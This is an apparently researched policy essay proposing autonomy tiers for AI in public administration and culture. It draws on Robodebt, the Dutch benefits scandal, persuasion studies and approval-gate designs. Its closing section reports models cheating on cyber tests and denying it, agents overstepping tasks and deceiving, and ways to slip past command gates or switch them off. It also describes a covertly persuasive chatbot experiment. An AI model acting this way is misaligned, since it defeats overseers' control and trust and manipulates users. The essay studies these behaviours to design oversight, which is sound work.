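In July 2015 Australia's government began a scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which became known as Robodebt. A royal commission, an official inquiry that can compel evidence, later investigated it. According to the commission's account, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, software compared the income claimants had declared with the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files for each year and could ask employers for details. Under the new scheme, claimants had to explain the mismatches themselves online, sometimes for work done five years earlier.

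If a claimant didn't reply or couldn't explain, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. But the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost the job, and then claimed A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. If the employer's record covered the whole year, the software would spread the earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. If that income were high enough to rule out the benefit, the office would demand A$6,500 from a student who owed nothing, and could add a 10% penalty.

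Officials had evidence of the fault before the scheme began. In 2014 the department's analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, lawyers in a second department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Senior officials then removed the word "averaging" from the proposal that went to ministers.

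Public criticism grew in late 2016, and the minister added a manual step before each averaged debt. This didn't help much, because the averaging continued. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department didn't appeal, but it didn't apply the ruling to anyone else, and it kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019.

The department therefore had no detection delay, because it had the evidence in advance. Stopping took more than four years from the launch, and two years and eight months from the tribunal's ruling. Better error detection alone would not have prevented this.

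About 433,000 people received illegitimate debts, according to the Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice*. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.8 billion, but it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

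Refunds returned people's money, and later payments compensated for some of the distress, but neither could help the families of people who had died. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme. It knew of a third death and was confident that there had been others.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax office treated parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share as entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't prove a payment of €300 might have to return all of it.

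From 2013 the tax office also used software that learned from past claims to score new ones for the risk of error. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the software gave no reasons for its scores. An official who knows only that a family is "high risk" may assume there is fraud and look for evidence of it.

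Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The National Ombudsman had been publishing warnings about harsh fraud policy since 2010, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), but the highest administrative court still upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published its findings in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), and the cabinet resigned a month later.

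The government pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. This may be far too little for a family that lost its home or business, and money cannot make up for some losses. More than 1,600 children of affected parents went into care. Some of them would probably have gone into care anyway, but the others cannot get those years back. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) mentions 23 cases in which children had returned home. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a second inquiry, told parliament that the feeling of having been outside the law's protection cannot be repaired.

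Poor records also made compensation inaccurate. Officials assumed that their records of letters to parents were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had never received a letter. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that many payments had gone to parents who weren't entitled to them. The ministry replied that it couldn't tell how many without reassessing every file, according to NL Times (2026).

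### What carries over to AI

Neither scheme used today's AI. Robodebt relied on arithmetic division, and the Dutch software only scored claims. A speaker at the Dutch hearings said of the decisions in that case, "They were not automated decisions." Both affairs are mainly evidence about governments, and a government with the same attitude could do similar harm with paper forms.

But software let Robodebt pursue far more people than its staff could have investigated, and an AI agent could do the same with more complicated cases. Both governments also made citizens prove that the state's suspicions were wrong. Outsiders could at least understand Robodebt's averaging and show by hand that it was wrong. If a language model misjudged irregular income in one case out of 20, claimants would find the pattern much harder to detect.

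The two affairs are also evidence against relying on an approver. Dutch officials reviewed claims and Australian staff performed a manual step, but in each country they worked under the same bad rule as the system. An operator that tests its reviewers with planted errors should therefore include decisions that follow the office's rules but are still unlawful.

### When an appeal works

An appeal restores a person's position only if they know about the decision and why it might be wrong, and have the time, documents and money to contest it. They must also win before they lose something the office can't return.

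Robodebt made it hard for people to challenge their debts at every stage. Its early letters didn't properly explain how the debts were calculated or give the number of the scheme's helpline. Appealing to the first tribunal was free, but claimants needed old payslips to show what they had earned. Refunds averaged less than A$2,000 a person, so hiring a lawyer seldom made sense.

Under Robodebt, a successful appeal corrected only one case. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so a claimant in Perth couldn't learn that one in Melbourne had won on the same point. The Royal Commission concluded, according to a summary by the Attorney-General's Department, that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure this large. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends publishing significant first-level rulings, telling people in plain language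 when a decision is automated, and creating a body to audit such systems.

Suppose an office makes 20,000 wrong decisions. If 40% of the people affected realise that something is wrong, a quarter of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the office will correct 1,600 decisions, or 8%. An office that used successful appeals to measure its errors would miss the other 92%, so it should instead check a random sample of decisions, including those nobody has contested.

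The timing is easier to fix. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer a hearing before they end someone's welfare payments. If payments continue until the hearing, a claimant can still pay the rent, and a wrong decision is restorable. The office will lose some money to people who turn out not to qualify, and it has to count that loss as part of the cost of being able to correct its mistakes.

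### Reversing an election

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how disruptive it is to undo a vote. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been low in the polls, won the first round on 24 November. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Four days later it annulled the whole election, after the government released intelligence documents about a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

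More than nine million people had to vote again. The election authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, the outgoing president stayed past the end of his term and then resigned, and Romania didn't elect a successor until 18 May 2025. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, and not based on classified intelligence alone.

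The second election replaced the first but could not recreate it, because the candidates were different and voters knew what had happened. Some of Georgescu's supporters will probably always believe that the court stole his victory. A counting error is much easier to undo if officials have kept the paper ballots. An election office can therefore let software count votes if people recount a random sample by hand before anyone takes office. The persuasion of voters is harder to undo, because a recount cannot correct it.

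### What governments use AI for now

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" for public procurement in September 2025. Diella had begun that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people find services and obtain official documents. Rama said it would take over decisions on public tenders step by step and make them free of corruption, but Reuters reported that the government gave no details of how people would oversee it. The decree made Rama himself responsible for the system, and Diella's work at the time was mostly clerical, so the title greatly overstated its role. If Diella chose the winners of tenders, it would need a much stricter tier, and whoever controlled its instructions could still favour a friend's company.

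Other uses are closer to ordinary office work:

- **Consultations.** A British government tool called Consult sorts public responses by theme. The Scottish government first used it in 2025, on about 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures, and officials checked the results.
- **Police reports.** Some American police forces use Draft One, which writes a first draft from the sound on an officer's body camera. California now requires officers to disclose such use and keep the first draft.
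- **Legislation.** The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and amend laws.
- **Health benefits.** Since January 2026, companies in six US states have used AI to review requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Only a clinician may refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse.

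In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. Both later explained that someone on their staff had used AI and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Withdrawing a ruling within days is fairly easy, but it would have come too late if the ruling had already sent someone to prison or let a landlord evict a family.

### Should a person decide even when AI is more accurate?

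In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher gives a reason for restricting AI that, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't depend on harm. "Algocracy" means rule by algorithm. Danaher argues that because the state may force people to obey its decisions, they should be able to take part in making those decisions and understand the reasons for them. Algorithms increasingly reach conclusions in ways that people can't follow, so relying on them makes government less legitimate, even if the results improve. He compares this with rule by experts, which many people would reject even if the experts usually chose well. He doubts that keeping algorithms out, or making them easier to understand, will fully solve the problem.

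On this view, a court that uses an accurate but inscrutable program to sentence people wrongs them, even when the sentence is right and they could appeal. Defendants are owed a reason from someone who can be questioned about it and, at least indirectly, voted out.

One reply is that human decisions can be just as hard to justify. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 5%. The applicants could question their judge, but the result depended heavily on which judge they got. A program would at least treat identical applications alike, if its designers removed any randomness.

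People are also biased. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that using an algorithm to decide who waits for trial in jail could cut the number of people held by up to 42% without raising crime. They simulated this on past New York cases, so the result doesn't show what judges would do with the algorithm's advice. An algorithm can also learn bias from the decisions it trains on and apply it in every courtroom that uses it.

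Delay is also unfair. An asylum seeker who waits four years for a human decision can't work or plan properly, and may prefer to have a program decide tomorrow.

These replies are strong where parliament has settled the rule and only a question of fact remains, such as whether somebody has worked the ten years that a pension requires. They are much weaker where the decision-maker has to choose between values, as legislators do when they set the pension age, because there is no agreed answer against which to judge accuracy. Sentencing falls between the two, since a judge applies the law but also decides how much mercy a person deserves.

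Danaher's condition of human control and comprehension is also not enough by itself. Anyone could understand Robodebt's arithmetic, and elected ministers defended it, but the scheme was still unlawful. Courts and auditors must be able to stop a scheme too.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have started arguing about the same question in public. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026), which relied partly on unnamed sources, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued in February for handing decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. It added that Amodei had described many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse,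 and that Anthropic says it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

Two rivals had taken the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief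 denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

Amodei also complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). All three companies sell or build AI that does more and more without people, so we can learn little from their statements about what any of them would refuse to automate.

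Amodei's distinction is sound, and his remark about life-critical cases fits it if he meant tasks such as driving. But the distinction doesn't settle the difficult civic cases. Calculating a debt is a task that software can complete from start to finish, and by doing it Robodebt governed hundreds of thousands of lives. For a benefits office, the more useful test is whether the output changes what a person must do, may do or is owed.

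### The European rule on automated decisions

European law already applies a similar test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can still contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

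According to regulators' guidance, the article still applies when an official approves whatever the software proposes. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. On that reasoning, an office can't avoid the article by adding a person who nearly always follows the computer.

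The rule still leaves a large gap, because a government can pass a law authorising its own automated decisions. Canada's directive is stricter on this point, since it requires a person to make the final decision when the impact is high.

### A tier for each function

The decision table covers only harm and reversibility, so it doesn't account for the argument from legitimacy. Civic functions therefore need one more rule. If a decision makes law, settles an election, or convicts or sentences someone, AI may work only at level 1, where a person directs the work and decides. This rule is a political judgement and doesn't follow from the ratings. A parliament could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, but it should do so by an open vote.

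Granting a benefit usually needs less caution than refusing one, but not if the office later reclaims money it paid by mistake, as the Dutch tax office did when it demanded repayment of years of benefits. The low rating for approvals below therefore applies only if claimants who answered honestly may keep what they received.

Police also should not arrest anyone on a tip alone, because the tip may come from a machine, as the false one in Philadelphia did.

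| Function | Criticality | If AI gets it wrong | Highest level for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing a copy of an official record | Low | Restorable | 5 |
| Sorting replies to a consultation | Moderate | Restorable, while officials keep the originals | 5, with an independent check |
| Approving a benefit claim | Low, below a cap | Compensable, by the office | 5, with a spending cap |
| Choosing claims for review | Moderate, if payments continue | Restorable | 5, with an independent check for bias |
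| Stopping a benefit at once | High | Neither | 2 |
| Stopping a benefit after notice and any appeal | High | Restorable | 4 |
| Demanding repayment of an old benefit | High | Neither | 2 |
| Awarding an ordinary public contract | Moderate | Compensable | 4 |
| Ranking tips for the police | Moderate, if staff read them all | Restorable | 5, with an independent check |
| Identifying a suspect for arrest | High | Neither | 2 |
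| Finding precedents for a judge | Moderate | Restorable, before the ruling | 5, with an independent check that each case exists |
| Deciding guilt or a sentence | High | Neither | 1, for legitimacy |
| Removing a voter from the roll | High | Restorable, if the voter has notice and time to object | 4; 2 close to an election |
| Counting paper ballots | High | Restorable, with a hand count of a sample | 4 |
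| Annulling an election | High | Neither | 1, for legitimacy |
| Drafting a bill | High | Restorable, until it passes | 4, if legislators have time to read it; otherwise 2 |
| Passing a law | High | Neither | 1, for legitimacy |

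## Culture and public debate

If AI changes a culture for the worse, people cannot restore its earlier state, because nobody keeps a record of what a country believed or enjoyed the way a benefits office records its payments. They may also disagree about whether the culture got worse. A musician may regard machine-made songs as a loss, while a teenager likes them.

Each act is also tiny, and the effect is spread over so many people that it may show up only in an experiment. Suppose a chatbot shifts its users' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). Researchers who surveyed users and non-users once would need about 27,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. They would need far fewer if they surveyed the same people before and after, but they would have to plan this before people started using the chatbot.

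Like the infrastructure-first view, *Memetic Capture* (2026) warns that people may not notice the damage because they change along with their culture. This is plausible but hard to test, because contented people would look much the same whether or not AI had misled them.

Four kinds of function need separate treatment: making works, ranking them, moderating speech and persuading people.

### Making works

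Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. In April the figure was about 75,000 a day, or 44% of uploads (Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). But these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, AI music makes up about 0.3% of genuine listening.

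AI music has not displaced human music on Deezer, but this may be partly because the company keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Its figures don't show what people would hear on a service that promoted such tracks. Deezer also licenses its detection software to others, which gives it a reason to present AI music as a serious problem.

Many listeners probably don't know when they are hearing AI-generated music. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer (2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, and one track is a small part of a large library.

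AI may also make people's writing more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas better on average, but those stories were more similar to one another. Each writer gained from using AI, so none had a reason to stop using it to keep the stories varied. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) found that an AI writing assistant made Indian participants write more like Americans.

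Other experiments suggest that AI's effect on the variety of people's writing and ideas depends on the model and how people use it. In Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), essays became more alike when people wrote with a model tuned on human feedback, but not with one without that tuning. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), showing people many AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied.

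*When ChatGPT is Gone* (2024), which followed 61 students, reports the most worrying result. Students who had used ChatGPT for creative tasks lost its benefits when they had to work without it, but their ideas remained more alike a month later. This is some evidence of lasting change, though from a small group. All these experiments used models that are now several generations old.

### Ranking and recommending

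The strongest evidence of lasting change comes from the social media platform X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off for people who already used it had little effect.

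Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was turned off. Turning off a recommender therefore doesn't by itself restore what came before. A platform could save each user's list of followed accounts and offer to restore it, but it couldn't restore the user's earlier opinions.

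The effects on opinion were small, at about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, and the researchers detected no effect on party loyalty. But the study lasted only seven weeks, and Widmer, one of the researchers, pointed out to PsyPost (2026) that people have used such feeds for years.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no effect on political attitudes. This reassured many people, but if the algorithm's influence persists after it is switched off, such experiments can't measure the effect it had already had on users.

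Ranking can also make people slightly less hostile. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Feelings towards the other party changed by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a longer test of five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, or roughly two and a half years of growth at the US rate of about 0.6 degrees a year. The new rankings had no detectable effect on knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Stray and colleagues measured these effects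 while the new rankings were still running, so nobody knows whether the improvement would last without them.

### Moderating speech

Moderation is the easiest of these functions to rate because each wrong removal affects a particular post, the platform can keep a copy, and the author has a reason to complain. But the harm depends on how long the mistake lasts, as it does when a bank holds a payment. Restoring an announcement of a protest doesn't help the organisers after the protest has taken place.

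In spring 2020 the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers away from work, so the company let software remove more videos without human review. YouTube removed about 11 million videos in three months, roughly twice the usual number. Owners appealed about 320,000 removals and won about half, compared with less than a quarter normally. The company then gave more of the work back to people.

Leaving a post up can also be a mistake. If the post is a threat, someone could be killed, so a platform should rate missed threats separately from wrong removals.

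### Persuading

AI is very persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. AI changed opinions more than ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters did, moving them 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point scale. It was also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for charity.

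AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

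Few people sit down to be persuaded outside an experiment. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a chatbot for everyday use and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a specific payment by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation in another group.

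The covert version had few chances to work because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the argument. Those who did didn't change their views much either. People in this group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

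The 1-point estimate is uncertain (range −1.6 to 3.7), although a more sensitive three-question measure showed a small shift. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change public opinion in a country by editing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a company that trains a model specifically to persuade, or that keeps trying for years. Velez and colleagues also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was strongest.

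A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If 10 million voters used a chatbot and it changed the minds of 1% of them, that would be 100,000 people. A campaign would need nearly 480,000 open conversations to change as many minds, even if none of the effect faded.

### Could culture drift away from people's interests?

None of these experiments lasted long enough to rule out slower change. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over culture even if no AI system tried to take it. The argument has roughly four steps:

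1. Until now, cultures have needed people to create them and pass them on. A culture that left its members unable to work or raise children tended to die out.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at producing songs, news and companionship, and it increasingly selects what spreads.
3. Once AI also does most of the work, a culture can harm people and still thrive, because it no longer depends on their labour.
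4. People lose influence over the economy and the state in similar ways, and each loss makes the others harder to resist. For example, a culture that treats human judgement as inefficient makes it easier to remove people from government.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that the need for human labour has restrained culture in the past. But it argues that people will still control demand if they own most of the wealth, even if AI produces most of what they watch and read. It also argues that people harmed by manipulative media will visibly do badly, that others will copy those who do well, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

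Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, as if people would never organise, resist or change their minds.

Evidence from music gives these critics some support. In the survey for Deezer, the share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37%. Deezer is also adding a switch that removes AI music from search results, which it says users asked for.

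The argument about demand has a weakness, however, because people don't always like what is good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations where this risk was greater. A company that follows its customers' ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

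Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible process but don't say how fast it would happen, so an operator can't use it to rate how critical a system is. Their argument better supports keeping human-run newspapers, orchestras and publishers going, for the same reason that the land registry should keep its paper deeds.

### Would tiers amount to licensing speech?

If a government required autonomy tiers for all cultural uses of AI, a novelist might need permission to let an AI model draft a chapter alone. Until 1695, England required printers to get official approval before publishing, and critics could fairly say that the rule would bring such licensing back. Officials would have to decide which works damage a culture, and they would have a conflict of interest because some works criticise officials.

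This objection seems decisive against tiers for making works. Readers can ignore a bad book, and laws against fraud and defamation apply regardless of how the author wrote it. The objection is much weaker against tiers for moderation, where the software acts on other people's speech. Requiring a person to approve certain removals protects the speaker.

A government would find it harder to set tiers of autonomy for AI that ranks content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to show can be a form of expression, so a government that dictated those choices would also be interfering with speech. But a platform can set tiers for itself, just as a newspaper decides which editor has to approve the front page.

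### Milder tools

Labels restrict speech very little, and 80% of people in a survey for Deezer want them on AI music. Spotify lets artists declare how they used AI, according to Fortune (2026), but people who upload tracks to commit fraud are unlikely to declare their AI use honestly. Labels may also do little to make AI-generated messages less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found such an effect.

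**User choice** lets the audience decide. About 41% of streaming users want to be able to filter out fully AI-generated music, and Deezer plans to offer such a filter before the end of 2026. But many people never change default settings, and the experiment on X suggests that switching feeds later may not undo the effects of the old one.

**Limits on reach** are stronger. Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks, but listeners can still find them in its catalogue. But the software that flags these tracks can make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 90,000 human-made tracks a day, 90 would disappear from recommendations daily, and a new musician might never find an audience. Whoever sets the limit also gains much of the power that people fear recommenders have. A platform should therefore publish its rule and give artists a quick appeal, and a government should be very reluctant to write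 the rule itself.

Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits as another tool. Outsiders could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers had become more political. This would help detect a change in the chatbot sooner without restricting what anyone may say, but it would not reveal changes in the chatbot's users.

### Functions that can have a tier

A cultural function can be assigned a tier only if people can agree on what a wrong action would be, somebody could notice it, and one operator controls the function. The ratings below therefore cover functions such as removing a post and leave out slow changes in a country's tastes. A platform or AI company could adopt these ratings for itself.

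When ranking posts, a platform should separate applying a rule from changing it. People can't approve the position of every post, but they can decide on a new rule and try it on a small random group of users first. Just before an election, there is no time to correct a mistake, so the platform could rely on a simple rule, much as a grid operator relies on a simple relay. It could show election posts newest first and limit how many each account can post.

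| Function | Criticality | If AI gets it wrong | Highest level for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing songs, stories or opinions | Not rated | No agreed error | No tier; ordinary law applies |
| Labelling tracks as AI-generated | Low | Restorable | 5 |
| Choosing the next song | Low | Restorable | 5 |
| Withholding royalties for suspected fake streams | Moderate | Restorable, if artists can appeal quickly | 5, with an independent check |
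| Applying an approved ranking rule | Low for each post; slow drift not rated | Restorable | 5 |
| Changing the ranking rule for political posts | High | Neither | 2 |
| Ranking election posts just before a vote | High | Neither | None; simple fixed rule |
| Hiding a post until staff review it the same day | Moderate | Restorable | 5, with an independent check |
| Removing election posts just before a vote | High | Neither | 2 |
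| Permanently deleting a user's account and posts | Moderate | Neither | 4 |
| Arguing openly for a campaign | Low, below a cap on people reached | Neither | 5, with a daily limit on conversations |
| Secretly steering users' political views | High | Neither | None; nobody should have this permission |

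## Enforcing a permitted level and changing it

A permitted level matters only if software outside the agent enforces it and somebody has the authority to change it. A benefits office can write "level 2" beside the task of stopping payments, but if nobody changes what the agent's login allows, the agent can still stop them on its own.

### Who sets the tier

The agent's developer, the operator and a regulator could each set the tier, and each has reasons to get it wrong.

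| Who | What they know best | Why they might allow too much | Why they might allow too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agent behaves in tests | An agent that replaces more work sells better | A strict limit moves the blame to customers who exceed it |
| Operator | The function and what relies on it | It saves wages, while others may bear the harm | Managers may want to protect their departments |
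| Regulator | Failures at many companies | It depends on the industry for information | The public blames it for accidents but rarely for delays |

The operator should usually propose the tier because it knows the function, but the manager whose budget benefits should not also approve it. If the function is highly critical, a regulator or outside auditor should confirm the rating, much as Canada requires more senior approval for systems with greater impact. Functions of low criticality, such as ordering packing tape, don't need a check from outside the company.

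ExxonMobil itself set the permitted autonomy levels for the two systems described in *Separating Capability from Permission*, and it set both one level below what the systems were capable of. An operator can therefore be cautious without outside pressure, but this example may not be typical, because companies seldom publish examples of their own carelessness.

### Holding an agent to its tier

The most reliable measure is to withhold permissions. If the benefits agent's login can save a draft but can't change a payment, the office doesn't have to trust the agent to follow instructions.

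Waghmare and Sufi built an *approval gate*, software that pauses an action until a person answers, for actions in their three least reversible classes. Before an action starts, an operator who wants to treat it as restorable from a saved copy must confirm that the copy exists. Once the agent has read data during a task, the gate also treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

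Waghmare and Sufi tried the gate on recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler gate that only distinguished reading from writing. But it would also have generated 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs. At that rate, an office with 1,000 tasks a day would get about 1,575 requests a day, which would take more than 14 hours to answer at 33 seconds each.

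Gates can also miss commands they should stop. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe a gate from their company, Pheo, that reads each command just before it runs. It sorts commands into 33 classes, 13 of which can never be cleared to run unattended. They gave an agent 53 published sets of instructions that included such a command. The agent tried to run one in 23 cases, and the gate stopped all 23. But the gate recognised only 52% of disguised commands, averaged over eight kinds of disguise, and it missed all three cases that downloaded a program in one step and ran it in another. It also runs on the same computer as the agent, so an agent that can edit files there could switch it off. The final limit should therefore be in a system the agent can't change, such as the payment software.

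Spending and rate limits reduce the damage from an error even when nobody notices it. If the payment software had let the agent stop at most 50 payments a day, the office that wrongly stopped 20,000 would have wrongly stopped no more than 50 on the first day.

Software other than the agent has to keep the logs, because the agent's own account may be false. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The AI Security Institute, which ran the test, has another AI model read the full record of each run. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because that model may miss some.

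The records have so far been fairly trustworthy. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in any of the incidents. METR therefore thinks routine monitoring could catch all of them, but this only helps operators who read their logs.

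The last measure is a manual fallback. The operator should test it by switching the agent off on an ordinary working day, doing the work by hand and measuring how much gets done, because a written plan can look complete even if the only person who knows the old software has retired.

### Certificates and allowed levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes recording a permitted level in a certificate from an outside body, while ExxonMobil's proposed Allowed Autonomy Level is an internal decision.

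| | Autonomy certificate | Allowed Autonomy Level |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency, non-profit or company outside the developer | The organisation that uses the agent |
| What it covers | One agent with a particular model, tools and surroundings | One application, including the staff and procedures around it |
| Evidence | The developer's "autonomy case" and the outside body's private tests | A capability rating, then a risk review |
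| After a change | The developer applies again, with a faster review for minor changes | The organisation can move the level up or down |
| Status | A proposal | In use at ExxonMobil |

An autonomy case is an argument, with evidence, that an agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. An outside body then tests a private copy of the agent to check this. At ExxonMobil, developers have to redesign an application if even the lowest level is too risky.

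Certification would work well alongside an organization's own decisions about what an agent may do. A certificate could tell a benefits office whether an agent really waits for approval, which the office would struggle to test itself. But the certifier wouldn't know that the office has two reviewers for 10,000 requests, so the office still has to decide what to allow. Certifiers could become lenient if developers pay them and can choose among them.

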